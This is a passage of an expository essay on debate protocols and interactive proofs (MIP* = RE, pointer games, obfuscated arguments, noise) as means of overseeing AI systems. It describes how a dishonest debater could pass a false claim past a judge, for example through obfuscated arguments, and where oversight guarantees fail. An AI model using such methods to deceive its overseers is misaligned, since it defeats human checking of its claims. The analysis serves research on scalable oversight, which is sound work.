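Competition doesn't remove every limitation of treating people as black boxes. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) designed a debate protocol for problems that split into smaller ones without becoming too sensitive to single errors. They proved that no protocol that uses human judgement only as a black box can find a flawed claim with substantially fewer queries. A protocol that did so would need some knowledge of how human judgement works.

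### A pointer game for halting

The pointer protocol in the last row of Irving's table is based on an idea from Paul Christiano. A debater must be able to commit to a two-dimensional table of any size, and the parties must be able to exchange pointers into it and verifiably move a pointer to a neighbouring cell. Two debaters can then settle whether a program halts.

The proponent claims that the program halts and commits to a table of its run. Each row records the machine's memory after one more step, with one symbol per cell. The cell where the machine is working also records its internal state. Since the machine moves by at most one cell per step, each cell's content depends only on the cell directly above it and that cell's two neighbours. The proponent points to a cell that contains the halting state. The challenger points to a cell it considers faulty, and the judge checks it against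 the three cells above, or against the program's input if it is in the first row.

If the program halts, the true table has no faulty cell, and the proponent wins. If the program runs forever, any table that shows the halting state must contain a fault, and the challenger wins by pointing to it. In both cases the judge looks at only a few cells.

But the judge may be unable to read the pointers. Since k bits can label at most 2^k rows, identifying a row in a run of T steps takes about log₂ T bits. Identifying a column takes about as many more, because the machine can reach at most about T cells in T steps. A pointer into a run of 2^300 steps has about 600 bits, and one into a run of 2^65,536 steps has about 131,000, or 16 kilobytes. Because the length of a halting run has no computable bound, some programs need pointers far too long for a polynomial-time judge to read.

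The judge must therefore handle pointers without reading them, and something it trusts must fetch the right cells. When a reader of the post worried that a malicious prover could keep the verifier busy forever, Irving replied that the verifier's work stays within a fixed polynomial of the input length. That holds if following a pointer counts as one step, regardless of the pointer's length. The pointer game is much simpler than the proof of MIP* = RE because it assumes this step, whereas the proof uses compression to do without it.

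For computations of limited size, the judge can read the pointers itself. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) consider a proponent who writes down the value of every gate in a circuit and a challenger who points to a faulty one. The judge reads the number of that gate, its claimed value and the claimed values of its two inputs, which comes to 23 bits for a circuit with a million gates. They also show that the number of bits must grow at least logarithmically with the number of places the judge may need to consult, because a judge who reads at most ℓ bits can consult at most 2^ℓ different places over all possible debates.

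Hubinger's pointer schemes reach R, while Irving's table has RE, because the protocols treat programs that never halt differently. In Hubinger's proof for imitative amplification, the human runs a machine for one step and asks the system what the machine will eventually answer from there. If the machine halts, its last step determines the answers to all the earlier questions. If it never halts, a system that always predicts "accept" is as consistent as one that always predicts "reject". The proof therefore covers only machines known to halt. In the pointer game, the proponent has to produce a finished run, so it loses if the program never halts. The two results are compatible, since Hubinger's is a lower bound and RE contains R. Irving's post describes RE as the problems that a Turing machine can resolve with unlimited time and memory, but that is the definition of R.

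### Is RE a ceiling?

For provers who share finite-dimensional entanglement, RE is an upper limit because a computer can search through their strategies. *The Connes Embedding Problem* (2021) calls this bound "seemingly silly" because it is so generous, but the theorem showed that it is exact. Provers with commuting measurements can establish that a program never halts, a problem outside RE. According to the catalogue entry *Class Description*, ordinary debate is limited to PSPACE, or to EXP if the judge may keep some messages secret from the debaters.

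RE cannot be the limit for competing debaters with pointers. Under optimal play in the halting game, the proponent wins if the program halts, and the challenger wins if it doesn't. To decide whether the program runs forever, the debaters can swap the answers they defend and play the same game. In general, a competitive game that settles a problem also settles the problem with yes and no exchanged. RE lacks this symmetry because it contains the halting problem but not its complement. The same difficulty arises for NEXP and cross-examination unless NEXP is symmetric, which nobody has proved. It doesn't arise for ordinary debate, which decides exactly the problems in PSPACE, because PSPACE is symmetric.

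With one more move, the pointer game can settle questions outside both RE and coRE, such as whether a program halts on every input. The challenger first commits to an input of any length. The proponent answers with a table that shows the program halting on that input, and the challenger looks for a fault in the table, including any mismatch between its first row and the input. Under optimal play, the proponent wins if and only if the program halts on every input.

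This doesn't let the judge compute the uncomputable. A proponent can also lose the halting game because it gave up on a program that would have halted later. The verdict "runs forever" is therefore reliable only if the proponent played optimally. In MIP*, by contrast, the verifier is protected against a false claim of halting however badly or dishonestly the provers behave.

"Ceiling" also has a second meaning in this literature, one less tied to RE itself. The judge remains a polynomial-time algorithm from NP to RE, and only the provers' resources and the rules that bind them change. Irving and colleagues hoped in 2018 that the judge's weakness need not limit what it can learn, and MIP* = RE is the extreme case of that hope. The theorem supports it provided someone can enforce the rules, which means keeping the provers apart in MIP*, or keeping the copies ignorant of one another and the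 pointers accurate in debate.

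## Which assumptions fail for real AI systems

The theorems about MIP* and debate assume that provers can share perfect entanglement, that they have unlimited computing power and use it without mistakes, and that the question has an exact meaning. None of these assumptions holds for real AI systems. Some of the failures only shrink the set of claims a judge can check, while others let false claims pass.

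### Entanglement

Current AI debaters run on classical chips, so they share no entanglement. Two copies of a language model share only their weights, their instructions and perhaps some random numbers, which complexity theory treats as a plan agreed in advance. If a judge could prevent two such copies from communicating, they would be the unentangled provers of MIP, who can establish claims in NEXP but not claims outside it.

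A modest supply of qubits would not change this. Kobayashi and Matsumoto proved that provers who share at most polynomially many entangled qubits can establish only claims in NEXP, as recounted in _QMIP = MIP*_ (Broadbent, Fitzsimons and Kashefi, 2010). Intuitively, this is because someone could write down the provers' whole strategy. Describing a shared state of 100 qubits takes 2^100 numbers, or about 10^30, and describing polynomially many qubits takes a list of exponential length, which NEXP allows for a written proof. _QMIP = MIP*_ also shows that a verifier with a quantum computer, who exchanges qubits with entangled provers, can check no more than a classical one.

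To get beyond NEXP, the provers therefore need entanglement that grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the input. According to Dong, Fu and colleagues (2023), in _The Computational Advantage of MIP* Vanishes in the Presence of Noise_, applying compression a fixed number of times yields protocols for computations of T steps in which the provers share roughly log T perfect EPR pairs. If T = 2^(2^n), where n is the input length in bits, then for n = 20 the provers need around a million pairs, and T has 315,653 digits. For n = 100, they need around 1.3 × 10^30 pairs and would also have to answer questions about a computation too long for any machine to run.

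The EPR pairs must also be perfect. Dong, Fu and their co-authors studied provers who have as many pairs as they like and make no errors of their own, but whose pairs all suffer a small, fixed amount of depolarising noise. With some probability, this noise replaces a pair with two unrelated random qubits. If the provers' answers have constant length, the verifier can then check only claims in NEXP. With perfect pairs and constant-length answers, it can check all of RE, so the noise removes the advantage. The provers cannot use error correction to remove the noise, because each holds only half of the damaged state and they cannot repair it without communicating.

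_A Dichotomy for MIP* in the Presence of Unital Noise_ (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, September 2026) extended this result to answers of polynomial length and showed that another kind of noise leaves the theorem intact. The paper covers noise that leaves each prover's own results evenly split between 0 and 1. Under such noise, the verifier can check all of RE if the provers' shared pair is still entangled and some measurement still gives them perfectly matching results. Otherwise, the verifier can check only NEXP.

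Without noise, provers who measure their halves of an entangled pair at the same angle always agree. Depolarising noise might lower their agreement to 95% at every angle, and the verifier can then check only claims in NEXP. Dephasing noise might also lower it to 95% at 45° but leave it at 100% at 0°, and the verifier can then still check every claim in RE. Complete dephasing lowers agreement at 45° to 50%, which makes the pair no better than a shared coin toss and again limits the verifier to NEXP.

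Provers with dephased pairs can partly undo the damage without communicating. Each regroups its own qubits according to an error-correcting code and discards some. Let λ be the strength of the remaining correlation at 45°, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for a coin toss. This procedure leaves a mixture in which a perfect entangled state has a weight of at least λ², however large that state needs to be. If λ is 0.1, honest provers can still win a game at least 1% of the time. The verifier can use parallel repetition to make the game so hard that dishonest provers, those with a false claim, win at most 0.01% of the time. It then plays 300 such games and accepts if the provers win any of them. Honest provers pass with probability at least 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, and dishonest provers pass with probability at most 3%.

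This result is unlikely to make the theorem apply in practice. Any depolarising noise added to a dephased pair destroys the perfect agreement at 0°, and the 2023 paper by Dong and colleagues cites experiments suggesting that depolarising noise dominates in neutral-atom quantum computers. A better defence of the theory of oversight is that it does not need entanglement, because competing debaters with accurate pointers can settle whether a program halts without it, but only if they play well.

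### Computing power and optimal play

Soon after Hubinger published his ranking in July 2020, a reader used it to argue against the schemes it ranked. The reader's premise was that, in practice, nobody can build a machine that solves problems outside P. The schemes would solve such problems if every system used a best possible strategy, so no physical machine can use those strategies. But the existing arguments that the schemes are safe are about systems that use them, so they would not show that the systems people actually train are safe.

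Another reader replied that this takes the complexity classes too literally. The polynomial-time judge stands for a person, so the first premise means that nobody can build a machine that solves problems its human judge cannot, which is much less plausible. Complexity classes also describe how the required time or memory grows with a problem's size, not what is feasible at a given size. For example, a person can solve a logic puzzle with fewer than ten clauses even though the general problem is NP-complete (as hard as any problem in NP), but cannot multiply a trillion numbers even though multiplication is in P. On this view, the proofs are a sanity check, like a proof that a learning algorithm would find the best policy if it had unlimited data.

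A commenter also questioned whether the ranking measures what people want from AI. An AI system could be valuable for estimating the efficiency of a new wind turbine, even though the task may take only polynomial time, because nobody has yet written the program. Hubinger agreed that arguments about optimal systems don't automatically apply to trained ones. He did not think this was necessarily a problem for the schemes, but said they need guarantees that also hold when systems are not optimal.

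The replies weaken the first premise but do not close the gap that Hubinger conceded. A proof about optimal strategies does not establish how often a judge will be wrong when the strategies are good but not optimal.

Bad play is more serious in debate than in MIP*, because a challenger who overlooks a flaw lets a false claim win. In MIP*, provers who play badly fail to convince the verifier of some true claims, but they do not help false ones to pass.

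### Flaws that neither debater can find

A challenger may miss a flaw that is too hard to find, even if the challenger is as capable as its opponent. Suppose N is the product of two 1,024-bit primes, N ends in 1, and neither debater can factor it. The proponent claims that neither prime ends in 3. To support this, it splits the candidates that end in 3 into a lower and an upper half and claims that neither half contains a factor of N.

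If the original claim is false, one of these two claims is also false, but the challenger doesn't know which. It has to guess, and guess again after each of about a thousand further splits, so it will almost certainly guess wrong at some point. The debate then ends with a single candidate that does not divide N, and the judge sides with the proponent. The proponent can win this way without knowing the factors, since it only has to keep denying that the range under discussion contains one. Cross-examination doesn't expose this, because every copy gives the same denial.

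Debate researchers call this an obfuscated argument. A judge who rejected every argument of this form would also reject sound ones, because a proponent with a true claim would produce the same debate. In the prime-counting debate of Irving and colleagues, the challenger always knew which half to attack, but only because it could count the primes in each half.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that recent work has extended the guarantees of debate to debaters with limited computing power. In doubly-efficient debate, a protocol from 2023, the honest debater can win with work polynomial in the length of the disputed computation, even if its opponent does exponentially more. The honest debater therefore doesn't need unlimited computing power, but it must still be able to run the computation. Testing every candidate factor of N would take more than 2^1,000 steps, so the guarantee does not help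 in that example.

Prover-estimator debate, from 2025, addresses obfuscated arguments. The prover breaks its claim into smaller ones, and the estimator assigns each a probability. The prover then picks one and argues that its probability is too high or too low. The estimator does not have to find the flaw as long as the prover cannot show that the estimator's probabilities are wrong. A prover who also doesn't know the factors of N will struggle to show this.

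The guarantee for honest provers applies only to stable arguments, whose conclusions do not change when the probabilities of the smaller claims shift slightly. An argument with a million essential steps is not stable if small doubts about each step add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. It is an open question how many of the arguments people would want to check are stable.

### How much the judge must read

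Human time is another limited resource. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure it by debate query complexity, the smallest number of bits a judge must read to settle a question correctly. They prove that when the judge reads a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length, debates can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly. This class extends PSPACE by giving the judge a fixed hint of polynomial length for each input length.

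A judge who reads very little of a debate can settle any question that a polynomial-time judge can settle by reading a whole one. To make this possible, one debater writes out every step the judge would take in evaluating the full debate, and the other points to a step it considers wrong. The judge then checks only that step, which means reading 33 bits if evaluating the debate takes a circuit of about a billion logic gates.

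Letting the judge toss coins does not substantially reduce how many bits it must read. It would also be hard to prove that a specific problem requires the judge to read noticeably more. If the judge had to read at least log₂ n + 6 bits for a problem in NP with n-bit inputs, any circuit that solves the problem would need at least 8n gates. The best proven lower bound for an explicit problem in NP is about 5n gates.

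This result is about the judge's time and still assumes all-powerful debaters. It also makes the verdict depend on very little evidence. A judge who reads 33 bits cannot notice that the challenger has pointed to a sound step and missed the faulty one. If a human judge misreads the disputed step, nothing else in the transcript corrects the mistake.

### Questions without an exact meaning

In complexity theory, a problem is a fixed set of strings, so every question has a right answer before the debate starts. "Does this program halt?" has one, but "Is this medical advice good?" doesn't until someone defines good advice.

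One can reply that the right answer is whatever the human judge would conclude after examining every step of the argument, and that debate reaches this conclusion with less effort. Debate theorists use people as black boxes in this way. This makes the question precise enough for a theorem, but the theorem then guarantees agreement only with the judge's considered opinion, which may be wrong.

Even when a safety claim is defined exactly, the verifier may be unable to check it. Suppose X is a precisely defined action, such as deleting a certain file. A program can try every possible sequence of inputs on an AI system and halt if the system ever does X. The claim "this system never does X" is then equivalent to the claim that the program runs forever, which the provers in MIP* cannot establish in general.

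People who deploy AI systems can usually settle for a weaker claim than "the system never does X". A typical claim would be that the system does not do X within a fixed number of steps on any input of up to 10,000 bits. There are about 2^10,000 such inputs, too many to test, but the claim no longer involves the halting problem. If the number of steps is polynomial in the input length, the claim lies in PSPACE, so a single untrusted prover with enough computing power could establish it without entanglement. In a debate, a challenger could refute a false claim of this kind by naming one input on which the system does X within that limit.

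The single prover's method needs a description of the system and of X as a circuit, and no such description of X is available if X means "something a person would object to". The challenger can handle that case, since a person can look at what the system did on the input the challenger names. But the challenger has to find a bad input first, just as safety testers have to find prompts that make a system misbehave, and a failed search does not prove that no bad input exists.

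### Written proofs that a computer checks

AI-generated mathematics avoids most of these difficulties by using a much older kind of verification, the checking of a finished text. When a computer checks a Lean proof, such as the one of MIP* = RE, the check involves no questions, second prover or opponent. The computer checks every step and rejects false ones, so the author's skill and honesty do not matter. Obfuscation is not a danger either, because nobody has to guess where the flaw is.

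Checking a proof in Lean works only if the proof is short enough to write out, a condition that interactive proofs were designed to avoid. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions, but people still have to check that the definitions of "verifier", "entangled value" and "halts" mean what they should. For MIP* = RE, mathematicians had settled those definitions long before. A written proof can also establish that a particular program never halts, but to prove that an AI system never causes harm, someone would first have to write a definition of harm that a computer could check.
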